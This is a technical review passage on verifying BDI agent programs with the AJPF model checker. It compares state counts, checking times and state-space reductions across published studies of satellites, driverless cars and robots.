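Besides the cruise-control agent with seven plans, the satellite study includes a second car agent, which changes lanes. It follows the British Highway Code, so it keeps to the left lane unless it is overtaking. Its 17 plans make up the second-longest plan library in the study. It has seven percepts, so each draw has up to 128 outcomes. Dennis and colleagues proved that the car changes lane only when it believes it is safe to do so. They also checked a robot that searches collapsed buildings for survivors, on a 3 by 3 grid. The printed part of its program has six plans. They give no state counts or times for these agents.

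In *Model Checking AORTA*, Jensen (2015) checked two Gwendolen agents that write a scientific paper together. AORTA is a component that lets agents reason about an organisation, including its roles and the duties that come with them. Alice, the editor, has seven plans, and Bob, a writer, has three. Both agents also use five rules that determine how they take on roles, accept duties, delegate work and report that it is done.

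The plans do very little. For example, when Alice acquires the goal of writing the abstract, her plan just adds the belief that the abstract is written. This simplification was sensible because Jensen wanted to test how the agents coordinate, but ten of these plans represent much less behaviour than ten of the satellite's. The whole system has 251 states, and generating them took about 10 minutes.

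A driverless taxi has the highest published count among these AJPF studies. *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle* (Fernandes, Custodio and colleagues, 2017) describes a taxi programmed to collect passengers on a grid, avoid obstacles and, if a crash is unavoidable, hit the obstacle that would cause the least damage. The check described in the paper concerns this last choice, and uses one fixed layout with a single ride and obstacles on three sides of the car. Each obstacle can cause low, moderate or high damage, giving 27 arrangements.

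AJPF explored 25,465 states for this small scene. The taxi's memory probably accounts for some of them. The agent records which directions it has tried from each square to avoid repeating a failed route, so two runs that reach the same square by different routes can leave it with different beliefs. Fernandes and colleagues call their work a first result and intend to add traffic lanes and moving obstacles.

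AJPF can also check components that are not BDI programs. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, applied it to a "consequence engine", which predicts the outcome of each action open to a robot and keeps only the least harmful. The engine consists of two rules, a score for each kind of outcome, and an order of priority that puts humans before robots. It has no plan library.

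They first placed it in a robot on a 5 by 5 grid with a hole in the middle. Two simulated humans may walk towards the hole, and the robot can try to divert them. AJPF verified that the robot always reaches its destination. It could not verify that nobody falls in, because the second human can fall when the hole lies between them and the robot. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, calculated that the second human falls into the hole 72 per cent of the time.

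They then checked the engine on its own, with four abstract actions. Each action could have any combination of four bad outcomes, such as a human falling into the hole or the robot colliding with something. This gives 16 yes-or-no facts and 65,536 combinations, all of which AJPF explored. The paper gives no state count, but the engine stores the predicted outcomes as beliefs, so each combination should produce at least one distinct state. If so, this search was more than twice as large as the taxi's, although the engine has only two rules.

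More recent agents are not larger. The agent in the inspection robot of Benjumea and colleagues has a single plan, which is enough for a safety function that only has to stop the robot. The tutorial program in the 2024 MCAPL manual produced 2,055 states. Luckcuck and colleagues describe a rover with a more demanding job. It has to patrol a nuclear waste store, take radiation readings, keep its distance from the storage drums and avoid highly radioactive areas. But this rover is a worked example for a proposed design that they had not implemented when they wrote about it.

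### The figures side by side

In the table below, "plans" means plans in the printed code, and "inputs" means whatever the environment can vary at random. A dash marks a missing figure. The satellite and cruise-control study dates from 2014 at the latest, because the consequence engine paper lists it as forthcoming in that year, although one version of the study is dated 2018.

| Program | Year | Agents run together | Plans | Inputs that vary | States | Time |
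|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic auction | 2009 | 5 | 2 each | None | 1,706 | 1 h 6 min |
| Contract net | 2011 | 3 | 12 each | None | 79 to 294 | – |
| Rubbish-clearing robots | 2011 | 2 | 9 and 1 | Positions of two pieces of rubbish | 23,655 | 9 h |
| Satellite | by 2014 | 1 | 21 | 2 to 8 facts or messages | 33 to 16,609 | 10 s to 1 h 19 min |
| Formation leader | by 2014 | 1 | 11 | 4 messages | 1,381 to 3,333 | 11 min to 1 h 5 min |
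| Cruise control, one lane | by 2014 | 1 | 7 | 4 percepts | – | – |
| Cruise control, changing lanes | by 2014 | 1 | 17 | 7 percepts | – | – |
| Search robot | by 2014 | 1 | 6 | 1 percept | – | – |
| Paper-writing agents | 2015 | 2 | 7 and 3, plus 5 shared rules | None | 251 | 9 to 13 min |
| Consequence engine on its own | 2015 | 1 | None (2 rules) | 16 predicted outcomes | – | – |
| Taxi | 2017 | 1 | – | Damage levels of 3 obstacles | 25,465 | – |
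| Inspection robot | 2025 | 1 | 1 | 1 percept | – | – |

The list is not complete. For example, researchers have also used AJPF on agents for a platoon of road vehicles and for an unmanned aircraft.

Long programs do not have the highest state counts. The taxi and the satellite with three faulty thrusters are single agents, the rubbish-clearing robots are a pair, and most of their states come from what they remember and what can happen around them. The number of plans also doesn't reflect how much each plan does, as with the paper-writing agents, and it leaves out belief rules. The formation leader has seven, which determine, for instance, whether every position has a satellite and which formation should come next. A programmer could have written some of this logic as plans, which would have made the program look longer without making it do more.

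As in the contract net, the state counts depend on the property as well as the program. The satellite figures are sizes of product automata, which can contain the same program state several times. A search can also stop early, so a low count can understate the program's size. Jensen showed in 6 states and 14 seconds that Alice eventually becomes the editor, because that is the first thing that happens. Checking requirements that must hold throughout a run took all 251 states of the same program and between 8 minutes 46 seconds and 13 minutes 10 seconds.

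The counts also do not all use the same unit. Fernandes and colleagues report "environment states", a term the other studies do not use, and may have counted something other than product states. AJPF generally evaluates a property only at the end of a full reasoning cycle, so a single state can represent a lot of computation, which makes a figure of 251 states in 10 minutes less surprising.

Each count also applies only to the environment that the researchers allowed. The satellite agent, for instance, has 33 states if nothing breaks and nobody sends it a message. Even the count of 16,609 states covers only 8 of the agent's 25 possible facts. Both counts describe the same agent, so the size of its state space is meaningful only when the inputs are also specified.

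The satellite, paper-writing and taxi checks all ran on modest laptops with 8 gigabytes of memory and processors of 2.7 or 2.8 gigahertz. Faster hardware would help, but not by much where the checking time grows exponentially. In the basic auction, each extra bidder multiplied the time by seven to ten, so a computer ten times as fast could handle about one more bidder in the same time.

Researchers also tend to publish the checks that finished. Several deliberately chose small examples, to illustrate a method or keep a safety function simple, rather than looking for the largest program AJPF could handle. The published results therefore show the minimum AJPF can do. The clearest failure among them, on the satellite property with eight assumptions, was caused by the formula rather than the 21 plans.

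These studies provide little basis for comparison with agents in practical use. The satellite agent comes closest, because it was written to control hardware, if only on a test rig, and has the longest plan library in the table. Its size suggests that an agent built for practical use can have a program short enough to verify, although the team verified it only with most of the agent's inputs switched off.

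The verified programs on record have 1 to 21 plans per agent, with up to six agents running together in the contract net. No BDI agent on record receives more than eight independent on-off inputs each time inputs are drawn. Complete searches with published figures covered between a few dozen and about 25,000 states and took between 10 seconds and 9 hours.

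## Where the verification time goes

The time an exhaustive check takes is roughly the number of states multiplied by the average time to produce one. AJPF's state counts are small for a model checker, but it took 9 hours to cover fewer than 24,000 states of the rubbish-clearing robots. That is an average of more than a second per state, which is very slow. The time per state needs its own explanation, because a tool can reduce it without reducing the number of states, and vice versa.

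### The same robots in three model checkers

The rubbish-clearing robots allow the most direct comparison, because researchers checked them with three tools. *Verifying Multi-Agent Programs by Model Checking* (Bordini, Fisher and colleagues, 2006) uses a version in AgentSpeak, an older BDI language. The first robot, with nine plans, searches the 5 by 5 grid, carries any rubbish it finds to the second robot, and returns to where it left off. Its arm may need up to three attempts to pick up a piece. The second robot stands beside an incinerator, and its only plan is to burn any rubbish on its square.

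Bordini and colleagues translated the program automatically into Promela, Spin's input language, and into Java, for JPF. For their 2011 paper, Dennis and colleagues rewrote the program in Gwendolen and checked it in AJPF. All three checks used the same property, that eventually the first robot intends to continue its search and believes that it is checking squares.

| Tool | States | Time | States per second |
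|---|---|---|---|
| Spin | 333,413 | 66 seconds | about 5,070 |
| JPF, with the program translated into Java | 236,946 | 18 hours 49 minutes | about 3.5 |
| AJPF | 23,655 | 9 hours | about 0.7 |

AJPF visited a tenth as many states as the older JPF version and spent about five times as long on each, so it finished in half the time. Spin visited 14 times as many states as AJPF and still finished almost 500 times faster.

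The rates can be compared only roughly, because the tools count states differently. The Promela translation divides the reasoning cycle into four steps, and Spin considers every order in which the two robots can take them, whereas a turn in AJPF is normally a whole cycle. The two versions of the robots may also differ slightly, since Dennis and colleagues do not mention the unreliable arm. The checks took place years apart, with different versions of JPF and probably on different computers. Even so, these differences seem unlikely to explain a roughly 7,000-fold gap between Spin's rate and AJPF's.

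The gap between Spin and JPF was much smaller on an easier task. With both pieces of rubbish at fixed positions, Spin took 5.25 seconds and JPF took 76.63 seconds, about 15 times as long. With random positions, JPF took about 1,030 times as long. Some of Spin's 5 seconds was probably fixed overhead, such as compiling, which would understate the gap on a small task. Bordini and colleagues agree that JPF seemed to scale worse, but note that they used an old version of it.

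### Why each state is expensive

Spin converts the model and the property into a C program, compiles it, and runs it directly on the processor. The robots' Promela translation is also very compact. It represents every name as an integer and stores beliefs, events and intentions in lists whose maximum lengths the user sets. If an agent needs more intentions than the list can hold, the check aborts. Beliefs cannot contain nested expressions. The translation therefore accepts only a restricted form of AgentSpeak, which Bordini and colleagues designed to keep the state space finite.

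AJPF runs the agent program itself, through several layers of software. A Gwendolen program runs in an interpreter written in Java and compiled to bytecode, the basic instructions of a Java virtual machine. Such a machine normally runs directly on the computer, but here JPF takes its place. JPF is a virtual machine written in Java, so it needs an ordinary Java virtual machine to run it (Artho, Pařízek and colleagues, *JPF*, 2024). For every bytecode instruction in the interpreter, the ordinary machine has to execute the part of JPF that carries out that instruction and records its effects on memory.

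JPF groups all the instructions between one choice and the next into a single transition. In an agent program, a transition may include a complete reasoning cycle. Dennis and colleagues blame AJPF's long running times on the many bytecode instructions in each transition.

Suppose the cruise-control agent has just acquired the goal of reaching the speed limit. The interpreter looks through the plan library for plans with this trigger, and finds one whose guard requires the belief `can_accelerate`. The agent does not store this belief, so the interpreter finds the rule for it and checks in turn whether the agent believes `safe`, `driver_accelerates` and `driver_brakes`. Each check matches logical expressions against the stored beliefs. JPF has to simulate every instruction involved in this one decision, and repeat the work in each state where the agent has to make it.

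A longer plan library increases the time spent on each state, even if the number of states stays the same, because the interpreter has more plans to consider. Belief rules and the property have a similar effect. After each interpreter step, AJPF rechecks whether every basic statement in the property is true, for example whether the agent believes `safe`.

### Generating the states once

While the agent runs inside JPF, another part of AJPF runs directly on the ordinary virtual machine and builds a simplified graph of the state space. Each state in this graph consists of a number and a list recording which of the property's basic statements are true. AJPF pairs the property's automaton with this graph, so it never has to execute the agent again just to follow the automaton.

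Dennis, Fisher and Webster (2015), in *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification*, exported the graph so that another model checker, Spin, could do this second part. They had AJPF build the complete graph without checking properties, then wrote the graph out in Promela. For example, a state with one successor, in which agent 1 does not believe `bad`, becomes `state0: bag1bad = false; goto state1`. Spin therefore doesn't have to model plans or intentions.

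They tested this on a formation leader for four satellites, similar to the one in the satellite study and again with random messages in place of the satellites. The first property was that the leader never believes something bad has happened, and each of the other five added one more assumption. The first assumption was that whenever the leader has informed satellite 1 of its position, the leader eventually believes that the satellite is maintaining that position. Basic statements are the separate beliefs that a property mentions.

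| Assumptions | Basic statements | AJPF alone | Generating the graph | Spin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 11 min 20 s | 11 min 17 s | 4 s |
| 1 | 3 | 13 min 9 s | 13 min 4 s | 5 s |
| 2 | 5 | 15 min 27 s | 15 min 30 s | 7 s |
| 3 | 7 | 18 min 19 s | 18 min 18 s | 11 s |
| 4 | 9 | 22 min 14 s | 21 min 54 s | 16 s |
| 5 | 10 | Failed | 22 min 3 s | 24 s |

In the five checks that AJPF completed alone, generating the graph would account for at least 98 per cent of the time, so a faster algorithm for temporal logic would make almost no difference. The checks take longer as the property gets longer, but so does generation, which involves no temporal reasoning. Dennis and colleagues conclude that the number of basic statements to keep track of matters much more than the complexity of the temporal formula.

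The last property is an exception. AJPF ran out of stack space while building the automaton, before the size of the agent's state space could matter. Spin used a separate program to build the automaton and finished in 24 seconds. AJPF's automaton was also the obstacle for the satellite property with eight assumptions. Exporting might have helped there too, though eight assumptions are considerably harder than five.

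Exporting saves time only when there are several properties, because AJPF otherwise executes the agent from the beginning for each one. The five successful AJPF runs took 80 minutes 29 seconds in total. Generating one graph with all nine basic statements took 21 minutes 54 seconds, and the five Spin checks add 43 seconds, for a total of 22 minutes 37 seconds, which is 3.6 times as fast. This assumes Spin would be about as quick on the graph with nine statements as on the smaller ones, which seems safe because each check takes only seconds.

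A user could instead join all requirements into one long property and run AJPF once. Dennis and colleagues consider this the ideal, but in their experience people more often check a program several times against smaller properties. Joining requirements can also make the automaton larger, and AJPF failed with larger automata.

The absolute times should be treated with some caution. *Using Agent JPF to Build Models for Other Model Checkers* (Dennis, Fisher and Webster, 2013) had reported the same six checks taking about half as long on a computer with the same description. The first took AJPF 5 minutes 25 seconds instead of 11 minutes 20 seconds. The later paper does not explain the difference. The benefit of reusing the graph was similar, though. The five separate runs took about 37 minutes, while generating the graph once and running five Spin checks took 9 minutes.

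### Exporting to a probabilistic checker

AJPF can also export its graph to PRISM, which calculates probabilities. To support this, Dennis and colleagues extended AJPF to record the probability of each outcome of a random choice. Their example is an unmanned aircraft whose sensor detects 90 per cent of the aircraft on a collision course. AJPF alone could prove that the agent evades whenever it believes a collision is coming. PRISM calculated a probability of 0.9 that the agent evades when a collision is actually coming, taking into account the cases where the sensor fails.

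The five models of this kind had 16 to 408 states. AJPF took 1 second on the smallest and 19 seconds on the largest, while PRISM took 1.3 seconds on each. AJPF's time rose roughly in proportion to the number of states, at 14 to 21 states per second. In the satellite checks, AJPF had covered only about one to seven states per second on a similar laptop, so the time per state varies a great deal between programs even with the same tool.

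*Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024), which presents a checker for another agent language, calls AJPF particularly slow and objects that the most complicated case in the comparison with Spin and PRISM had only 408 states. The criticism of AJPF's speed is fair, but 408 is the state count for the largest aircraft model. The leader agent's graph was almost certainly larger, since it took at least 11 minutes to generate, though Dennis and colleagues don't give its state count.

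### What exporting costs

Exporting gives up the early stopping that AJPF uses for "eventually" properties. A graph intended for several properties has to include what happens after the expected event, because another property may depend on it. For the largest aircraft model, the exported graph had 408 states and took 19 seconds to generate, whereas AJPF alone needed 343 states and 13 seconds to check a similar property. The properties were not identical, so early stopping may not explain the whole difference. If it does, checking a second property on the same graph would be enough to make up for the extra time.

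It also becomes harder to simplify the program for one property, for example by removing code that cannot affect that property, because the simplified program may be useless for the next one. The graph records only the basic statements that the user listed beforehand. If the list omits the leader's belief that two satellites have the same position, AJPF has to generate the graph again to check whether the leader ever believes this. It also has to regenerate the graph after any change to the agent's program.

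For certification, the main drawback of exporting to Spin is that it adds a second tool. A certifier may require evidence that each verification tool is reliable, a process called tool qualification, which can be expensive. Spin and AJPF would both need qualification, and possibly the combination as well. Dennis and colleagues do not think that exporting makes the result less trustworthy, because AJPF already checked properties on an automatically simplified graph. They have more confidence in Spin's handling of temporal logic, developed over decades, than in their own. They also suggest that AJPF could save its graphs and reload them later, which would keep everything in one tool but give up Spin's advantages, including its ability to handle the longest property.

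### Have newer versions become faster?

In 2006, Bordini and colleagues expected to make their checks at least ten times as fast by moving some of the Java code out of JPF and running it on the ordinary virtual machine. By 2011, Dennis and colleagues could report that JPF itself was orders of magnitude faster than previous versions. They had also tried moving the algorithm that matches logical expressions out of JPF, but the results were inconclusive. Code that runs outside JPF is fast because JPF does not follow its individual steps. For the same reason, JPF cannot automatically restore the data that such code changes, so this approach works only for parts of the interpreter that do not need backtracking.

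AJPF now uses this technique. The description of its current source code, MCAPL Project's *mcapl/mcapl*, mentions alternative versions of some methods that run outside JPF to increase efficiency, but gives no measurements. *The MCAPL Framework* (2024), which describes that year's release, does not mention any gain in speed. The tutorial check in the 2024 manual ran at about 147 states per second, far higher than any of the older rates. But that was a small teaching example on a different computer, so it does not show how much of the improvement is due to AJPF.

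Artho and colleagues' history of JPF reports no general speed gain in recent years. Most of the work went into supporting Java 11, which took about five years. AJPF does not benefit from this yet because its 2024 release is still tied to Java 8. Artho and colleagues also note that JPF's default shortcuts for recognising visited states and deciding which thread orders to skip can, in rare cases, make it miss an error. Users can choose a fully exhaustive search instead, but it is sometimes significantly slower.

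Much of the time spent on each state is due to how the tools work, and engineers could reduce it. It is less clear that they could match Spin's speed while still executing the original program, since Spin worked on a restricted translation. Suppose they did, and AJPF became 7,000 times as fast. In the basic auction, where each new bidder multiplied the number of states by about six, users could add nearly five bidders without waiting longer. If each new on-off percept doubled the checking time, they could add about 13 percepts. If it quadrupled the time, as it might when any combination of percepts can follow any other, they could add about six. This would be a large improvement, since agents in published checks have never had more than eight such inputs, but a search that tries every combination would still be far too slow for an agent with a hundred independent percepts.

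## Removing states that cannot affect the result

A checker can also search fewer states instead of reducing the resources each one needs. Many states differ only in ways that don't affect the property being checked. A reduction leaves out such states and guarantees that the property holds on the smaller system exactly when it holds on the original. A simplification, such as switching off the satellite's thruster faults, may change the answer, because some errors may occur only when a thruster breaks.

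Most of the reductions below work because repeating a state doesn't affect temporal formulas that lack a "next" operator. Suppose the cruise-control agent believes `safe` for five steps in one run and two in another, then accelerates in both. Apart from repetition, the property's basic statements go through the same sequence of truth values in both runs. Such runs are called stutter-equivalent, and any formula whose only temporal operators are "always", "eventually" and "until" has the same truth value on both, though a formula with "at the next moment" may not. *On-the-fly State Space Reductions* (Pelánek, 2005) sets out which logics each kind of reduction preserves, and several common ones preserve linear temporal logic only without "next". AJPF's property language lacks that operator, so these reductions are safe to use with it.

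### Running several steps as one

An atomic section is code that the checker runs as a single step, without switching to another thread. Suppose two agents each run one six-stage reasoning cycle. If the checker can switch between them after every stage, there are 7 × 7 = 49 joint positions and 924 possible orders. If each cycle is atomic, there are 4 positions and 2 orders. With n agents, the number of positions falls from 7ⁿ to 2ⁿ, which is still exponential but grows much more slowly.

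Merging steps preserves the verdict only if the steps are local, meaning that other agents can neither influence them nor observe their intermediate results. The steps must also not change whether the property's basic statements are true along the way.

AJPF runs an agent for a whole cycle at each turn and checks the property once per cycle, so it could miss two kinds of error. The first is a condition that exists only within a cycle. If an interpreter executed a whole plan body in one cycle, a plan could add the belief `bad`, act on it and delete it, and the check at the end of the cycle would not detect that the agent had believed `bad`. This is less likely in Gwendolen, which executes one deed per cycle.

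The other kind of error depends on agents' cycles overlapping. In the AgentSpeak cycle that Bordini and colleagues translated for Spin, an agent reads its messages and percepts first and acts last. Suppose two robots want the same charging point. If one robot must finish its cycle before the other starts, the first can see that the point is free and take it before the second looks. On two separate computers, both robots could look before either moves, and then both try to take the point. Spin can find this error because the translation lets it switch between agents partway through a cycle. A Gwendolen agent perceives after it acts, so it can act on a percept from an earlier cycle, and the error can occur even if agents run whole cycles one at a time.

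### Recognising equal states

The search backtracks when it reaches a state it has already visited, so the number of states it explores depends on which fields are compared. An interpreter may number its intentions as it creates them. If an agent returns to the same beliefs, goals and plans, but with intention 17 where it previously had intention 12, the checker treats this as a new state. JPF lets programmers exclude fields like this number from the comparison. When the field is a counter that increases without limit, excluding it can make an endless search finite.

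Excluded data must not affect what the agent does later. Pelánek calls a variable dead in a state if changing its value there does not affect future behaviour. A cycle counter used only for statistics is dead. If a plan makes the car brake after 1,000 cycles, the counter is not dead, and excluding it could hide an error. Even then, if the program only tests whether the counter has reached 1,000, all higher values are equivalent and the checker can treat them as one.

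It is less obvious whether the order of stored beliefs can affect the result. A list of ten beliefs has more than 3.6 million possible orders, and sorting the list would reduce all of these states to one. But if the interpreter uses the first belief that matches a guard, the order may determine which of two robots gets a job, so sorting could change the result.

When agents are identical, the checker can reduce the number of states further through symmetry reduction. If ten agents run the same program and each is either idle or busy, there are 1,024 combinations, but only 11 possible numbers of busy agents. The checker can track only that number if neither the program nor the property singles out an agent. This would not work for the bidders in the auction experiments, because each bids a different amount and the property is about the highest bidder.

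### Exploring one order of independent steps

Suppose three agents each update a private belief once, and the property mentions none of these beliefs. The updates can happen in six orders, which together pass through eight joint states and all end in the same state. Partial-order reduction explores only one order and visits four states. For n agents, it visits n + 1 states instead of 2ⁿ.

The saving depends on the steps being independent, which means that neither can prevent the other and both orders lead to the same state. The checker must establish this before it explores the alternatives, usually by analysing the program text, and it must treat steps as dependent if it cannot show that they are independent. Agents that exchange messages or act on a shared environment have fewer independent steps. For instance, an auctioneer may end up in a different state depending on which of two bids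 arrives first.

Partial-order reduction also doesn't reduce the branching caused by random percepts, because the 16 combinations that the cruise-control agent may receive are alternative inputs, not different orders of the same steps. Most of the larger AJPF searches involve a single agent, and inputs are their main source of branching.

Pelánek tested these kinds of reductions with three model checkers on a large set of published case studies from outside agent programming. The savings could be significant but were generally less dramatic than the "drastic" savings researchers had often claimed. Researchers had usually demonstrated a new reduction on one or two well-chosen examples.

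### Deleting plans that cannot matter

Property-based slicing shortens the program before the search begins. Bordini, Fisher and colleagues (2004), in *State-Space Reduction Techniques in Agent Verification*, introduced a version for AgentSpeak, adapting a method for logic programs. It has three stages:

1. Build a graph of dependencies. Its nodes are the triggers, guards and steps of all plans. Edges lead from a plan's trigger to its guard and steps, from a step to any plan it can trigger, and from an action through its effects on the environment to the plans that respond to those effects.
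2. For each basic statement in the property, find the nodes that can change it. For B(ag, f), these are the places where the agent or the environment adds or deletes f. For A(ag, f), they are the steps that perform f. Mark every plan from whose trigger a path leads to such a node.
3. Delete all unmarked plans. If an agent has none left, delete the agent.

Suppose the cruise-control program had an extra plan that shows the station's name when the radio comes on. No path leads from this plan to `accelerate` or to a change in `safe`, so slicing removes it. If the plan also deleted a belief that an accelerating plan requires, there would be a path, and slicing would keep the plan.

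The algorithm distinguishes between goals and intentions. Slicing may delete the plans that would achieve a goal if the property concerns only whether the agent has that goal, but it must keep at least one of them if the property concerns whether the agent intends the goal.

The 2004 paper outlines a proof that the sliced program satisfies the property exactly when the original does. Bordini, Fisher and colleagues (2009) show in *Property-based slicing for agent verification* that the state spaces of the two programs are stutter-equivalent. The guarantee covers temporal formulas without "next" whose belief, goal and intention operators apply to simple facts. It does not cover properties about what one agent believes another agent believes.

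The test case was a Mars rover program with 25 plans, loosely based on a day's work of NASA's Sojourner. Spin checked two properties of the program. The first was that the rover places its spectrometer arm on a rock only when it believes it is in the right position. Slicing removed the four plans for sending data to Earth, because the rover uses them only after the measurement. The second was that once the rover intends to transmit its remaining data, eventually none is left unsent. For this property, slicing removed only the plan for reacting to ordinary rocks that come into view, so Spin no longer had to consider the rover dealing with a new rock at every possible point during transmission.

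Each slice cut the checking time by about 26 per cent. Spin's built-in slicing did not reduce the state space, because it works on the translated program and cannot identify which parts correspond to beliefs or plans.

Slicing does not remove the percepts that the deleted plans responded to. Bordini and colleagues note that the user would have to remove them by editing the environment's code by hand. In the radio example, the plan is gone but the environment still draws `radio_on` at random, which doubles the number of combinations at each draw.

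### Slicing for Gwendolen

The first method probably never existed as a working tool. Bordini, Fisher and colleagues write in *Model Checking Rational Agents* (2004) that they generate slices automatically, but their other paper from that year describes the slicer as still under construction. Winikoff, Dennis and Fisher write in *Slicing Agent Programs for more Efficient Verification* (2019) that the earlier team did all its slicing by hand. The later account is probably right, since Fisher belonged to both teams.

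Winikoff and colleagues designed a new method for Gwendolen and AJPF. It follows the order in which an agent executes steps and tries alternative plans, and it can remove part of a plan. It replaces each step that cannot affect the property with `skip`, which does nothing, and can then remove most of these `skip` steps.

They applied both methods to a nine-plan version of the cruise-control agent, with the familiar property that the car accelerates only if the agent believes `safe`. The new method deleted three plans, including both that brake. Braking is irrelevant to this property because the environment draws percepts at random whatever the car does, so braking never makes `safe` more likely. In an environment where braking widened the gap, the braking plans would matter.

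The old method deleted six plans, including the three that make the agent wait when it cannot accelerate. Deleting those three is a mistake because the Gwendolen interpreter goes into a tight loop and stops reading percepts when an agent has a goal but no applicable plan. The sliced agent could therefore get stuck where the original would have continued, and the checker would miss whatever the original did next. The check took 12.4 seconds for the full program, 5.1 with the old slice and 5.3 with the new one, but only the new slice's time fairly measures the gain from slicing.

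The larger test checked that the satellite agent, with three faulty thrusters, eventually believes it is holding its position or has a broken thruster. The distributed version has 35 plans, more than the printed listing, and the full check covered 117,554 states. This is the largest AJPF search with a published count, more than four times the size of the taxi's. Both methods reduced the program to 24 plans. The old method did not change the checking time. The new one also removed parts of the remaining plans, which reduced the search to 67,670 states.

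| Program | Removed | Cut in time | Other savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars rover, placing the arm | 4 plans | 26% | 33% less memory |
| Mars rover, sending data | 1 plan | 26% | 21% less memory |
| Rover program in the 2009 article, one property | – | 61% | – |
| Cruise control, new method | 3 of 9 plans, parts of others | 58% | – |
| Satellite, new method | 11 of 35 plans, parts of others | 29% (38 to 27 min) | 42% fewer states |

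AJPF's developers listed slicing as future work in the early 2010s. The 2019 software was a prototype outside AJPF that built and marked the graph automatically, but a person had to prepare the program and make the final deletions. The team had not yet completed a proof of correctness. Slicing does not appear to have become part of AJPF since.

### Reductions for GOAL

GOAL is another BDI language with its own model checkers. In *State Space Reduction for Model Checking Agent Programs*, Jongmans, Hindriks and van Riemsdijk (2012) combined slicing with partial-order reduction for GOAL programs. They could not apply existing algorithms directly because an agent's state consists of beliefs and goals instead of ordinary program variables. They redefined the basic relations between steps so that both techniques could use them, which saves computation when a checker applies the two together. They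 implemented the reductions and found that performance was in line with known results from traditional model checking. If Pelánek's survey is a fair guide to those results, the savings are useful but rarely spectacular.

More recent work on vGOAL, a variant of the language, speeds up the search without removing any states. Yang and Holvoet (2025), in *Efficient Model Checking with Semantically-Equivalent Models for vGOAL*, store computed transitions so that the checker does not recompute them when it revisits a state. The amount of computation now grows with the number of states, rather than with the number of states times the number of goals. In tests with up to three delivery robots, the state space eventually stopped growing as they added goals, and the number of robots had a greater effect on its size.

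### A smaller total or slower growth?

The measured savings are modest compared with exponential growth. Cutting the satellite's states by 42 per cent divides their number by 1.7, so adding one on-off percept would more than cancel the saving if it doubles the number of states. Even the 61 per cent cut in time, the best in the table, would offset little more than one such percept. Neither saving would offset the growth from adding another bidder to the basic auction.

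In principle, partial-order and symmetry reduction can replace exponential growth with linear growth when agents are independent or interchangeable. Slicing can have a similar effect if someone also removes the irrelevant percepts from the environment. The cruise-control agent with sixteen extra percepts about the weather and the radio would then return to 16 combinations per draw, and adding more irrelevant percepts would not increase that number.

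Winikoff and colleagues suggest, as future work, going further by using the logical structure of the property. For example, the property might be that an agent performs an action only when it holds a certain belief. If the action appears only as the first step of plans whose guards require that belief, no other plan can affect the property. Both accelerating plans in the cruise-control program have this form, so a tool could check this property by examining only those two plans.

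Each slicing experiment compares a program of one size with its slice, so the experiments cannot show how often such large gains occur. None of them added percepts or agents step by step to test whether the sliced program grew more slowly. Whether it does will also depend on the property being checked. For example, a fault in any of the satellite's three thrusters can prevent it from holding its position, so a reduction must keep all three when checking that it holds position. Whole-cycle turns slow the growth, but AJPF already uses them, and the sixfold increase per bidder occurs even with them.

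## Simplifying the environment

Reductions such as slicing remove states without changing the verdict, but they mostly work on the agent's program. Much of the state space comes from the agent's surroundings, and no exhaustive search could include a real road or orbit, because positions, speeds and pressures vary continuously. Dennis and colleagues avoid this problem with two simplifications. They replace the physical world with an environment that supplies every combination of percepts, and they replace requirements about what really happens with requirements about the agent's beliefs.

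The two simplifications depend on each other. The random environment contains only reports about cars, not cars themselves, so it is meaningful to ask what the agent believes and does, but not whether two cars collide.

The main alternative is a hybrid automaton, a model in which each state has its own equations of motion and certain conditions trigger a switch to another state. Dennis and colleagues argue that tools for checking these models scale poorly as decisions become more complex. Analysts who use these tools often simplify the controller instead of the environment. They keep the physics and let the controller make any decision, which can produce false alarms about choices the real controller would never make.

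### From beliefs back to the world

Dennis and colleagues use their search robot to show how to get from a result about beliefs to one about the world. On a 3 by 3 grid, AJPF verified that if the robot never believes it sees a human, it eventually believes it has been in every square. They then added three assumptions:

- The robot believes it sees a human exactly when it is in the human's square.
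- The robot believes it is in a square exactly when it is there.
- The human stays in one square.

Together these imply that the robot finds the human. Suppose it never believed it saw the human. It would eventually believe it was in each of the nine squares, including the human's. Since its beliefs about its position are correct, it would be in that square, and since its sensors are correct, it would believe it saw the human, which contradicts the supposition. So at some point the robot believes it sees the human, and they then share a square. Dennis and colleagues also proved this automatically with a tool called the Logics Workbench.

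The proof fails without the assumption that the human stays put, because the human could keep moving into squares the robot has already left.

### Turning measurements into facts

Dennis and colleagues call the software that turns sensor readings into percepts an abstraction engine. In the satellite, it receives the current position as numbers and requests a calculation of the distance to the target, which returns "yes" or "no" depending on whether the satellite is close enough. It then adds or removes a fact such as `close_to(middle)`. Each thruster report contains the pressures in two incoming fuel lines, the output pressure, a current and a voltage. The engine adds or removes `broken(x)` based only on the output pressure.

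The engine also translates the agent's commands. When the agent asks to change a fuel line, the engine sets the valves, records the new line, waits, and removes `broken(x)`. If the pressure is still low, the engine adds `broken(x)` again after the next reading.

A special symbol in the engine's code marks every addition or removal of a fact that the agent can see, so Dennis and colleagues could list the possible percepts by searching for it. Route names were harder to handle because another program generates them and there is no fixed list. But the agent passes each name on without examining it, so a single placeholder, `plan`, could represent them all. The team made these selections by hand and hoped to automate the process so that nobody would overlook an input.

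Since the checker never runs the abstraction engine, it cannot detect mistakes there or in the distance rule behind `safe` in the cruise-control example. That rule compares where the following car would stop if it accelerated for one reaction time and then braked gently with where the car in front would stop if it braked as hard as possible. If a programmer forgot the distance that the following car covers at its current speed during the reaction time, then at 30 metres per second and with a reaction time of half a second, the software would report `safe` with at least 15 metres too little room. AJPF would still verify that the car accelerates only when the agent believes `safe`. Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Formal verification of autonomous vehicle platooning*, use a similar component and also assume that vehicle control and interactions with the environment are correct.

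### Counting the satellite's inputs

The next table groups the satellite's 25 on-off percepts by type and shows how many the environment could supply in the three kinds of check on a single satellite without messages.

| Kind of fact | All listed values | No faults | One faulty thruster | Three faulty thrusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to a position | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Route to a position ready | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
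| Thruster broken | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Thruster using a fuel line | 6 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| **On-off percepts** | **25** | **2** | **4** | **8** |
| **Combinations at each draw** | **33,554,432** | **4** | **16** | **256** |

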